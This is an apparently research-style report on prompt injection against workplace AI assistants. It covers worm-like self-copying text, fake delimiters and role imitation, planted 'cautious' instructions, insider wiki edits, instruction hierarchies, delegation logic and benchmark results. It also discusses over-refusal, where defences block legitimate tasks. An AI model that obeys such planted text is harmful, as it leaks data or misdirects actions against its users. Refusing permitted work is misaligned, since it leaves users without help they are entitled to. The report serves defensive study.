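### Text that copies itself

In Morris II, a 2024 demonstration, planted text spread from one email assistant to the next. Each recipient got the text from a colleague's real account, which made every copy look more trustworthy than the original.

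On a wiki, similar text would need assistants to retrieve it, reproduce it, and save the result where other assistants can find it. Suppose assistants use an infected page in *n* new documents, a share *c* of those documents reproduces the text, and people save a share *s* of them to the wiki. Each infected page then leads on average to

*R* = *n* × *c* × *s*

new ones. With invented figures of 10 documents, 20% reproduced and half of those saved, *R* is exactly 1. Above that the text tends to spread, and below it the text dies out. If employees had to approve assistant-written pages before saving them, *s* would fall.

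Rewriting sometimes removes planted text. In Dabirsiaghi's recorded session, the agent saved its own version of the attacker's guide, which left out the false approval. But when Dabirsiaghi compacted conversations in pi five times in a row, the share with a laundered line stayed at 67%. Summaries are supposed to keep things like user instructions, names and addresses, so text that looks like one of these is more likely to survive. A false address can spread without any instruction to copy it, because employees will copy it if they think it's useful.

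### What the safe rule costs

The safe rule is to give derived text the tier of its least trusted source. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that keeps results from one request to the next. A summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, even if a reliable model wrote it. The rule also covers decisions. If the agent pays a bill only because an untrusted email mentioned it, the payment counts as untrusted even if it contains no text from the email.

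As with labels based on write access, this rule would soon put most of a company's wiki pages in the same tier, in this case the bottom one. Suppose 5% of the original pages contain something from an outsider. A summary of ten pages chosen at random then has a 40% chance of including at least one such page (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A summary of ten such summaries, drawing on 100 different pages, has a chance of over 99%.

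Girrens and Wang's label checks cut attack success against agents to 0% on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 29%. On a version with several linked requests, it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on something it has read in an outside source.

Louck reports no loss of legitimate actions under a similar rule. The main difference is that SPA refuses a blocked action, while Louck's system allows it if two trusted parties agree and otherwise asks the user. Louck doesn't count asking the user as a failure. When Louck removed approval by trusted parties, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%. How often employees would be asked depends on how many of a company's facts have two independent sources, which Louck leaves to future work.

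Finer labels let more legitimate actions through. Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 legitimate actions that involved both trusted and untrusted text. The first rule blocked an action if any untrusted text was in view, so none of the 13 went through. The second rule checked only the source of each important value, such as a payment's recipient, and replaced an attacker's value if a trusted source supplied the right one. It let nine actions through and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

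The travel company could have the assistant summarise tickets and finance's pages for its wiki in separate runs, so that a stranger's claims don't lower the tier of finance's rules. The ticket summary would stay in the outsider tier but could still help answer ordinary questions. If finance wanted to add the new address to the travel page, someone would first have to check it with the hotel, using contact details that didn't come from the ticket.

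## Can a trusted document give the assistant instructions?

Suppose finance has phoned the hotel, confirmed the new address for disputed stays and added it to the travel page, and a second member of the team has approved the revision. This puts the page in the company's highest trust tier, so the assistant has good reason to believe it. But the page also contains instructions, such as the one telling employees to send receipts over 500 euros to finance. If an employee asks for the mileage rate, the assistant may retrieve that instruction too, and it would be strange for it to send an email in response to her question, however reliable the page is.

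### Believing a page and obeying it

Factual trust and instruction authority can vary separately, and the travel page offers an example of each combination.

| | The user has asked the assistant to follow it | Nobody has asked the assistant to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| High factual trust | Finance's receipts procedure, after she says "File my claim the way the page says" | The same procedure, when she only wants to know the mileage rate |
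| Low factual trust | A layout for trip reports in a guest's comment, after she asks for a report in that layout | A planted instruction to forward her receipts to an outside address |

Both cells in the top row contain the same text by the same people. Only her request differs, so the authority can't come from the text or its trust tier. In the guest's case, she can ask the assistant to use the headings from a stranger's comment, and it can do so without believing the rest of the comment, such as a remark that the mileage rate has gone up. Likewise, she decides what the assistant sends from her mailbox, but if she remembers the rate as 60 cents and finance's page gives 40, the assistant should believe finance.

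### "A says s"

Computer scientists made this distinction exact in the early 1990s, for networks in which a server receives requests from many people and machines. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin set out a logic built on formulas of the form

*A* says *s*,

where *A* is a principal (a person, program or machine that can make statements) and *s* is a statement. A server can't conclude *s* from "*A* says *s*", because it has learned only that *A* made the statement. It also needs the formula "*A* controls *s*", which is short for

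(*A* says *s*) → *s*.

An access control list, which records who may do what to a file, amounts to a collection of "controls" formulas.

Suppose the approved revision of the travel page states that the mileage rate is 40 cents and that the assistant should send this employee's receipts to finance. If the company accepts the revision's authority over the first statement, the assistant may conclude that the rate is 40 cents. It may not conclude that it should send the receipts, because that requires separate authority, which nobody has granted.

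The employee, *U*, can grant it by telling the assistant to file her claim the way the page says:

1. *P* says *m*.
2. *U* says (*P* controls *m*).
3. *U* controls (*P* controls *m*).
4. So *P* controls *m*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. So *m*, from lines 1 and 4.

Line 3 is company policy, which lets an employee decide who directs the handling of her receipts. If she has only asked about the mileage rate, line 2 is missing, so the assistant never reaches *m*.

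The logic also has a much broader relation, "speaks for". If *P* speaks for *U*, everything *P* says counts as something *U* says. An employee who let the travel page speak for her would let it order anything she could, including forwarding her whole mailbox. *A Formal Semantics for SPKI* (Jon Howell and David Kotz, 2000) added a restricted version, in which one principal speaks for another only regarding a chosen set of statements. The restriction matters on a wiki because the people who can edit a page in effect speak for it. If she gives control to the page in general rather than to the approved revision, any of 400 colleagues can decide where her receipts go.

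Yuri Gurevich and Itay Neeman built a related language, *DKAL* (2008), around what each principal knows. A principal that receives a statement learns that the sender made it, but comes to know the statement itself only if it also trusts the sender on that statement. Likewise, after reading the travel page, an assistant knows what somebody wrote there and can report it with a citation, even when it has no grounds to believe the text and no permission to act on it.

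These logics assume that the system can identify who said what, which a language model's prompt doesn't guarantee. They are useful here because they show what a rule about documents must specify.

### Retrieved text as information only

One answer is that an assistant should never treat retrieved text as a command. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, comes close to this. It says Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of principals: Anthropic, operators (the companies that build products on Claude) and users. It classes documents, search results and tool output as "conversational inputs". Claude may believe some inputs more than others. For example, it can trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of a low-quality website.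 But it should treat instructions in any of them "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded".

Under this rule, a text's origin affects how much Claude believes it but doesn't give it authority. A person's role in the conversation, not their identity, determines whether they are a principal. The travel company, as operator, can give Claude instructions in its standing rules, but a page Claude retrieves is only an input, even if the company's finance director wrote it. If one copy of Claude delegates parts of a job to other copies, it should treat their reports as inputs too.

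The best argument for the rule is that trust labels are often wrong, since pasting and feeds can hide where a sentence came from. If a high trust label let a document give instructions, every such error could give a stranger control of someone's mailbox. A stranger can still cause a wrong and possibly harmful answer when the label affects only how much the assistant believes the document, but he has to get a person or the assistant to act on it. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but accepts that rules make sense where errors are serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation, and both are true of planted instructions.

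Taken to its extreme, the rule would make the assistant ignore the page's procedure even when an employee asks for it. The constitution says Claude doesn't have to heed the instructions in a document, but it doesn't forbid Claude to act on them. In its example, a user shares an email that contains instructions, and Claude should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. If the user says "do what Anna asks in this email", Claude can do so on the user's authority.

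### A ranked hierarchy

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) ranks sources from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. This seems to give tools a little authority, enough to count when no other source has given an instruction.

There is a good case for letting the assistant follow some instructions from tools, since many of them are harmless. A calendar program may reject a request and require the date in another format, and a search tool may return a suggestion to narrow the query. Users don't want to authorise such things in advance, and an assistant that waited for permission would get little done.

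But a user doesn't consent to an instruction just by not objecting to it. Suppose someone adds a line to the travel page telling assistants to send a copy of every claim to an archive address. An employee then tells the assistant to email her claim to finance. She hasn't mentioned archives, so nothing she said conflicts with the added line, and an assistant that followed every unopposed instruction would send the copy.

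OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, is stricter. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists five levels of authority: root rules, which nobody can override; system; developer; user; and "guidelines", which context alone can override. Tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in anyone's message rank below these, with "No Authority". The model must treat instructions in such text as information unless someone with authority has delegated authority to the text.

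Under both documents, a tool's instruction loses to the user's when the two conflict. Their wording is also compatible, because "only when they do not conflict" is a condition that a lower-ranked instruction has to meet, and OpenAI doesn't promise that meeting it is enough. But a reader of the March article could easily conclude that the assistant should send the archive copy, which is a conclusion the Spec doesn't allow. One of the Spec's examples makes OpenAI's intention fairly clear. In it, a web page contains an instruction for language models to put a "Read more" link in their answers, and the correct answer leaves the link out even though the user hasn't mentioned links. The March article also refers readers to the Spec for its principles, so the Spec's wording should take precedence. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) named OpenAI, developers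 and users as sources of instructions and left out tools.

The looser wording could still matter in training. In every task in the dataset OpenAI describes in the March article, following a lower-ranked instruction would mean breaking a higher-ranked one. Such tasks teach a model which instruction to follow when two conflict. It is less clear that they teach it to ignore a lower-ranked request that no higher-ranked instruction opposes, and experiments are needed to find out how models behave in practice.

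A message's rank can also be misleading when a user pastes someone else's text into her request. The Spec tells the model to work out where pasted text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted. In one example, a user wants an email summarising some productivity tips, but the article she pastes ends with an order to search her mail for social security numbers and forward them. The model should write the summary, point out the order, and not carry it out unless she asks again.

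OpenAI last revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changelog lists an update to the chain of command, which ranks instructions. But thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the old and new versions and finds the chain fundamentally unchanged, so the no-authority rule probably remains. The Spec's list of risks now has a separate category for manipulation by third parties, which in 2025 was one example of a misaligned goal.

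### Delegation within a scope

A user who says "follow this runbook" gives the document some of her own authority. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition of a secure agent. The definition includes Instruction Integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, with words like "follow this recipe", she also authorises the actions that follow from it, but only "within the delegated scope". The five-line derivation above has the same structure.

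Qu and colleagues don't explain how to determine the limits of that scope, but OpenAI's Spec gives more guidance. In the Spec, an agreed scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the costs and other side effects the user accepts, and the points at which the assistant must stop and ask. The Spec recommends recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, and every scope has to expire. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything.

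The London example is also in the 2026 version, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Two other examples show that even broad permission has limits the user never stated. In one, a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model isn't allowed to invent a death in the family. In the other, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars without asking, but it may still have to stop because of the supplier's bank details.

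Users often delegate authority without saying so. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the October 2025 update to the Model Spec clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Under the Spec, the model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

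When a user makes a request, a document's origin affects its authority because it is evidence of what the user meant. An employee who asks the assistant to file a claim probably wants it to use the procedure that finance approved, not one that a guest typed into a comment. Finance's approval is a good reason to interpret her request that way, but without the request the assistant would have nothing to interpret.

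A company can give a trusted document authority over one subject, as it already does for employees. A new employee follows the expenses procedure that finance published without needing her manager to authorise it, because the company put finance in charge of expenses. The company can likewise give its assistant a standing rule that approved finance pages govern how it files expense claims, and an administrator can inspect or withdraw that rule. This is better than a general rule to obey everything in the top tier, which would also let a sentence on the travel page direct the assistant to change someone's calendar or share a folder, and would give attackers a strong reason to slip text past a reviewer.

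The 2026 revision makes it more important to know who is delegating. Keeping side effects small used to be a root rule, but thezvi reports that it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. The change may be minor in practice, since users could already agree to a wide scope. Even so, the assistant should accept such an override only in the user's own words. Otherwise someone could plant two lines in a page the user has told the assistant to follow, one to lift the restriction and another to exploit its removal.

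### Hard cases

The table compares the three approaches on cases where the text has a legitimate use. The "ranking" column uses the looser reading, in which an instruction counts if nothing opposes it.

| Case | Information only | Ranking | Scoped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook the user names | The steps show what she wants done | Follow unless something conflicts | Follow for this job |
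| Style guide | Evidence of how the company writes | Follow | Follow on matters of style |
| Instruction file in a code project | Evidence of how the project works | Follow | Follow for work on that project |
| Policy page that forbids the user's request | Tell her about the ban | Her request wins | Binding if the deployer delegated to it |
| Page edited after the user's request | Judge the new text again | Follow the new text | Follow the revision she meant |
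| Request for more caution | Consider it | Follow | Follow if it falls within the scope |

A runbook is a written procedure for an operational job, such as restarting a booking system after a crash. Its steps may include deleting logs or shutting down a server. An assistant that judged each step by how dangerous it looked would stop halfway. One that followed any instruction that nothing contradicted might run the same steps from any page it retrieved. Delegation handles this best, because the engineer on duty has named the document and the job. But it can't work if the assistant plans from her words alone, because the steps are in the runbook. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping outside text away from planning severely limits an agent in tasks like this.

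Runbooks also refer to other runbooks. If one step is to "follow the page on clearing the queue", following it would pass the control that the engineer gave the first page to a second. In the logic, this needs its own permission, because control over a step doesn't include the right to delegate it. Refusing all links would make many runbooks useless, so a sensible compromise is for the assistant to follow links to pages that the same team owns and has approved, and to ask about any others.

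For a style guide, the assistant's choice of approach usually makes no difference. Problems start when a guide covers more than style, for instance by telling staff to put the customer's account number in every subject line. In a similar case in the Spec, a shop's developer gives the model a customer's communication preferences and lets them affect only the model's style. The customer has asked for a polite closing line and for free shipping on demand. The correct answer includes the closing line and refuses the free shipping. OpenAI also counts leaving out the closing line as an error, so ignoring a delegated text entirely isn't a safe default.

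Software projects often contain a file, commonly named AGENTS.md, that tells coding assistants how to build and test the program. When a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act in line with such files, even if she never mentions them. The Spec says an AGENTS.md file in the current folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file among the user's downloads. Trusting files because of their folder, as a general rule, would repeat the mistake of trusting a wiki page because it is internal. If the user is working in a project she has just copied from a stranger, the file in the current folder is the stranger's. The Spec also tells the model to consider how much the user controls and knows about the text. This is a better guide than the folder, because she may have written her own project's file but has probably never opened the stranger's.

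A policy page can override a user's request if the company has delegated that authority to it. Suppose the travel page bars hotels over 180 euros a night without a manager's approval, and an employee asks the assistant to book one at 220. She hasn't delegated any authority to the page. An assistant that treats the page as information should tell her about the limit but let her decide. If the company wants the limit to bind her, it has to delegate authority to the page in its standing rules, which outrank her request. Those rules should name the approved revision, because otherwise anyone who can edit the page could ban a hotel for the whole company.

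Suppose an employee tells the assistant on Monday to follow the travel page for a claim it will file on Wednesday, and someone edits the page on Tuesday. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which an attacker corrupts a web page after the user last checked it. If the model can't tell where instructions came from, OpenAI tells it to ask before taking any action that could do harm. In another example, a user asks the assistant to carry out new security procedures from the company wiki, but someone has compromised the page, and it now contains steps to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The correct response is to question those steps and ask for confirmation.

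Almost anyone would stop at those steps, so the example gives little guidance on an edit that changes only the receipts address. thezvi similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Subtle edits can be handled by tying the delegation to a specific revision. The assistant then files the claim according to Monday's text, or shows the employee what changed and asks how to proceed. If she wants it to file a claim every month, Monday's text will eventually be out of date, so the delegation can extend to later revisions once finance has approved them.

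An instruction that only asks for more caution seems safe to follow, no matter who wrote it. If a planted sentence makes the assistant ask before sending receipts, the worst result seems to be an unnecessary question. In a related argument, Anthropic says Claude should comply with requests to pause because stopping is rarely harmful, but even then only if the request really comes from Anthropic.

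Attackers can also exploit instructions that sound cautious. In the ConfusedPilot study, planted appeals to privacy and confidentiality caused the assistant to hide a source and withhold an answer. The Spec warns that frequent confirmations for trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically, so a retrieved sentence that triggers twenty harmless questions could make an employee more likely to approve a harmful twenty-first. The assistant can reasonably follow a retrieved request for one more check if it tells the employee where the request came from. It shouldn't hide a source or withhold an answer just because of an instruction in a retrieved text.

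### Can information work like an order?

An assistant that treats every instruction as information may still do what the instruction asks. When it reads the planted request to send a copy of each claim to an archive, it may reason that the employee wants her claim paid and that the page describes how the company handles claims. It then concludes that she would want the copy sent, and sends the email. An attacker can make this easier by replacing the order with a false statement that finance pays only the claims it finds in the archive. A rule about instructions doesn't apply to that statement.

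In one of the Spec's examples, a user gives her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a US tax credit. A web page recommends instant verification through a URL that would include both numbers. OpenAI classes opening the URL as blindly following embedded instructions, even though the page only recommends doing so and it would seem to serve her purpose. The correct response is to look for a more legitimate source.

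Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to infer what people want. Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, including standards the user hasn't stated, without assuming too much about what she "really" wants. CNA reports that OpenAI's 2026 revision puts more weight on intent, asking models to understand what people intend and value rather than simply follow instructions literally. This often protects the user, since the assistant can infer that an employee doesn't want her receipts sent to a stranger. But a sentence planted in a document can also change what the assistant infers, which matters more when the assistant acts more on inference.

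One way to limit the problem is to let a page affect how the assistant carries out a request, but not which actions the request allows. Let *u* be what the user and deployer have said, *d* the retrieved text, and *f*(*u*, *d*) the action the assistant takes. The rule is

*f*(*u*, *d*) ∈ *A*(*u*), for every *d*,

where *A*(*u*) is the set of permitted actions, which depends only on *u*. If the employee asks for the mileage rate, *A*(*u*) contains only answers, so nothing on the page can cause an email. If she asks the assistant to email her claim to finance, the page can determine which form it attaches but can't add the archive as a recipient. For the runbook, *A*(*u*) could be any action on the booking server, with the usual tools, before morning.

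If she says "sort out my expenses", *A*(*u*) is so broad that the page can lead the assistant to do almost anything. The assistant should then agree on the scope with her before it reads the page, because a planted sentence could otherwise influence the scope it proposes.

The page can still do harm within *A*(*u*) by influencing which permitted action the assistant chooses. Qu and colleagues address this with a second property, Judgment Integrity. Suppose an agent makes a decision *J*(*q*, *d*) about a user's query *q* after reading untrusted data *d*, and an attacker adds content *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer. The decision should stay the same:

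*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ *δ* is the data with the addition. In their example, an agent reviews a research paper whose author has inserted a sentence praising it. The praise doesn't change the paper's contribution, so it shouldn't change the review.

The wording of a sentence added to the travel page may not show whether it should change the decision. A sentence saying that claims now need an archive copy changes the right way to file a claim if finance added it, but not if an attacker did. An assistant can apply the equation in this case only if it knows who wrote the sentence and whether that person can decide the matter. Qu and colleagues consider Judgment Integrity the least developed of their four properties, and they found that existing defences protect it very little.

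The 2026 Spec distinguishes predicting what a user wants from knowing what she has decided, and Clubic reports that a model should never confuse the two. A prediction may be enough for a step that is easy to undo. Infobae describes an example in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The assistant could similarly prepare a draft that copies in the archive, and tell her it has done so. Before sending the draft, the assistant should ask her, and explain that the archive address comes from the travel page and who added it, so that she doesn't mistake the address for the assistant's own advice.

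## Do models treat text according to its labelled source?

To follow the finance team's procedure and ignore a stranger's, an assistant has to identify who wrote each sentence and treat it accordingly. Software can label each passage with its source before the model reads it. Experiments show that models respond to these labels, but that the wording of a passage often matters more.

### Written labels and delimiters

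The simplest method is to write the source into the prompt. Software can add a line above a passage identifying it as part of a customer's ticket, and mark each end of the passage with a delimiter, such as an XML tag or a row of symbols. The standing rules include an instruction to treat everything between the delimiters as data. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so any company that builds its own assistant can do it.

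Delimiters help, but unevenly. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested them on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They cut the share of planted instructions that succeeded from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Enclosing the text in a random sequence, which an attacker can't guess in advance, worked better on the second set. On a set of maths-tutoring tasks, however, it raised the attackers' success rate from 17.2% to 26.6%.

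A delimiter is also just text, so an attacker can imitate the closing marker to make the rest of the passage appear to come from outside the document. Dabirsiaghi imitated the user's label in much the same way.

### Message roles

Chat formats offer a more official label, the message role. Tool messages rank lowest, so a company might expect that moving wiki passages from the user's message into a tool message would give some protection.

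*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested this idea on seven models that were grading answers. The software put each untrusted answer either in the user's message or in a pretend tool result, while an attacking model searched for text that would earn an undeserved grade. Using the tool result didn't reliably prevent attacks in any of the three grading tasks, and with maths answers it usually made them easier. A warning in the system message stopped even fairly strong attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in the user's message, but when the answer was in a tool message, attacks of similar rank succeeded 86% of the time despite a warning.

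A possible reason is that tool results are usually right in the training data. A calculator's output or the top search results are often more accurate than what the user believes. Models may therefore learn to treat the tool role as a sign that a text is reliable, although the role officially gives the text no authority. This was a small study, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned on, the tool message no longer did worse, but 27% of the attacks on it still worked.

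Ye and colleagues studied how models recognise roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations.

They then gave four open models text that real users had written, but put it inside tool markers. Despite the markers, the probe gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%. Stating in the text that it came from the user had a similar effect.

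This misreading also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, only the text around the command varied. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text. A sentence planted on the travel page could therefore influence a model more if it sounds like an employee's request, even if the software has correctly marked the page as a search result. The largest of the four models had about 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

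### Training on conflicting instructions

Developers can also train a model to respect the ranking of roles. According to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 with three levels: system, user and tool outputs. Researchers later tested models on as many as 12 levels.

OpenAI's training set for this purpose is described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which also states the ranking as a formula. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the system. Then

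*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves any response, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role narrows the choice further, but the model ignores a role's instructions if they would rule out everything the higher roles allow. This is the looser reading of the ranking, in which an instruction counts if no higher role opposes it.

Each training task begins with a high-ranking instruction that a short program can check, such as "Output must be valid JSON" or an order to keep a PIN secret. A second model, the attacker, drafts a lower-ranking message, tests whether it makes the model in training break the rule, and keeps revising it until the attempts run out. The model in training then earns a reward if its response passes the program's check. As the model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks.

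A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On two further tests that planted instructions in tool output, the model's score rose from 88% to 91% (CyberSecEval 2, a public test) and from 44% to 100% (OpenAI's internal test). The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can change theirs after a failure.

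To test the model against people who could do that, OpenAI paid 127 red-teamers, with a bounty for each successful attack. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. When the trained model also checked its own responses for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks came from the same categories as the training set, such as getting the model to use a banned word, so these rates may not apply to a workplace assistant.

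The red-teamers made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded. An outsider who emails an employee usually can't see how her assistant responds, so he can't refine his text over repeated attempts as they did. A dishonest colleague can, because he can test it on his own copy of the same assistant before he edits the wiki.

### How often models follow instructions from tools

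*IH-Benchmark*, from the security firm HiddenLayer, compares 32 model configurations (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). In 1,824 of its test cases, a tool returns text containing an instruction that the user never gave. In some of these, the model has to read a support ticket to do its job, and the instruction is in the ticket. The model passes if it doesn't follow the instruction.

On average, the models passed 69.6% of these tests, compared with 84.6% when a user tried to override the system's rules. The table shows pass rates for five of the models on the tool tests.

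| Model | All tool tests | Changes to the response's format | Disclosure of information | No warning about tools | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | 97.2% | 87.6% | 100% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 32.6% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
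| Average of all 32 | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.3% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The perfect score means that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a fixed collection that nobody was adapting to the model. The benchmark dates from July 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

Choosing a good model helps a company more than writing a good warning. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both passed about 31% of the tests without a warning, but a detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's score and barely changed Nova's. A company can't predict from a model's initial score how much a warning will help, so it has to test the warning on the model it uses.

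Models resisted instructions that looked harmful far better than trivial ones. When a ticket told them to close other tickets, they refused 94% of the time on average. When a tool's output told them to append text to their answer, they refused only 46.2% of the time. The extra text didn't conflict with anything the user had said. Models that responded to the source alone would have treated the two instructions alike. Many seem to have learned to recognise dangerous requests instead, which won't help against an edit that looks harmless, such as a change to the travel page about where to send receipts.

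The pass rate also depended on how the attacker presented the planted instruction. It averaged 75.4% when the instruction simply followed the genuine text, 69.6% when the attacker added fake boundaries, and 64.0% when the attacker also acknowledged the genuine text and asked the model to pause its original task. A detailed warning roughly halved this difference.

### The provenance audit of July 2026

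These benchmarks measure whether models resist attacks, but not how much a label contributes. Measuring that requires changing only the label. Liao, Huang and colleagues did this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (July 2026).

They prepared 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action, such as exchanging an item for a shop's customer. They wrote 250 and adapted the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each task had one right action and eight pieces of context, which could include the user's request, current records, old memories and notes from outsiders. The researchers checked which tool the model chose and two details of how it used the tool, such as the recipient of an email.

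The researchers added one statement to each task, with a line of text labelling its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. They changed only this label and kept the statement, its position and the rules about which sources count the same. Some statements supported the right action, while others competed with it, for instance by saying to cancel an order that should be exchanged.

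The researchers measured the model's support for the right answer with the score

*v* = Σ [log *q*ₜ − log(1 − *q*ₜ)],

where *q*ₜ is the probability the model gives to the answer's token number *t*, and the sum covers all its tokens. A higher score means more support. On average, the added statements changed the score as follows.

| Added statement | Marked trusted | Marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|
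| Supports the right answer | +0.448 | −0.052 |
| Competes with it | −2.079 | −1.098 |

For a one-token answer, a drop of 2.079 would cut its odds to about an eighth, and a drop of 1.098 to about a third. The untrusted marker therefore removed a little under half of the competing statement's effect. Under the rules, a statement with that marker should not have affected the answer, but it still shifted the model strongly towards the wrong one.

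Most of these shifts were too small to change what the model did. Across five models, swapping the marker changed the action in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting ones. When a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The untrusted label reduced the competing statement's effect but did not eliminate it, since the models erred in 6.7% of cases with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one.

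Individual models varied widely around the averages. Qwen3-4B changed its action in 0.8% of competing cases, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in 15%. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that ignores the competing statement under either marker would not be expected to change its action.

The prompts in this experiment included a written policy on which sources may decide what. Without the policy, errors caused by untrusted competitors rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. The policy also reduced errors caused by trusted competitors, and the models changed their actions about as often with it as without it. It seems to have made them better at the tasks in general without making them much more sensitive to labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests of false claims, stating the rule made fact-checking models change their verdicts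 more often when labels changed, in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Liao and colleagues also showed that a model can answer correctly and still be open to influence from a source it should ignore. In one task, a traveller authorises two bags, but an old note in the agent's memory says four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the traveller's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old note as well, it went back to two. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of their comparisons. An assistant might likewise ignore an unofficial travel page when the search also returns finance's page, but follow it when the search doesn't.

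The audit used open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. Its markers were plain text in the prompt, so it doesn't show how models treat message roles. The researchers filled the tasks with conflicting information deliberately, so an ordinary workplace would produce fewer such errors.

### Could a "trusted" label help an attacker?

If an "untrusted" label makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a text, a "trusted" label might make it more likely to follow instructions that someone has planted. A company that labels its reviewed pages as trusted would then make any planted instruction that the reviewer missed more likely to work.

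*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led classification of attacks, describes an attacker inside an organisation who sends the same planted instruction that an outsider might send. If the system treats internal mail as trusted, the insider's message avoids any restrictions that apply only to outsiders' text. This weakness is in the surrounding software and would exist even if the model ignored labels.

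No published experiment appears to change only whether a label calls the source trusted while keeping a planted instruction and its surroundings fixed. The July audit comes closest. It found that errors rose from 9.5% to 12.2% when competing statements carried the trusted marker, but those statements were not disguised attacks. The policy also allowed trusted sources to influence the decision, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable choices between two trusted sources that disagreed.

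Other evidence is indirect. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on personal assistants through skill files (69.4% succeeded), emails from trusted senders (60.5%) and web pages (38.4%). This matches the order in which one would expect an assistant to trust these sources. However, the researchers wrote and refined different attacks for each route, so the wording may explain the difference. The order also changed with the software around the model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often through skill files than through emails in one agent program, but the reverse was true in another.

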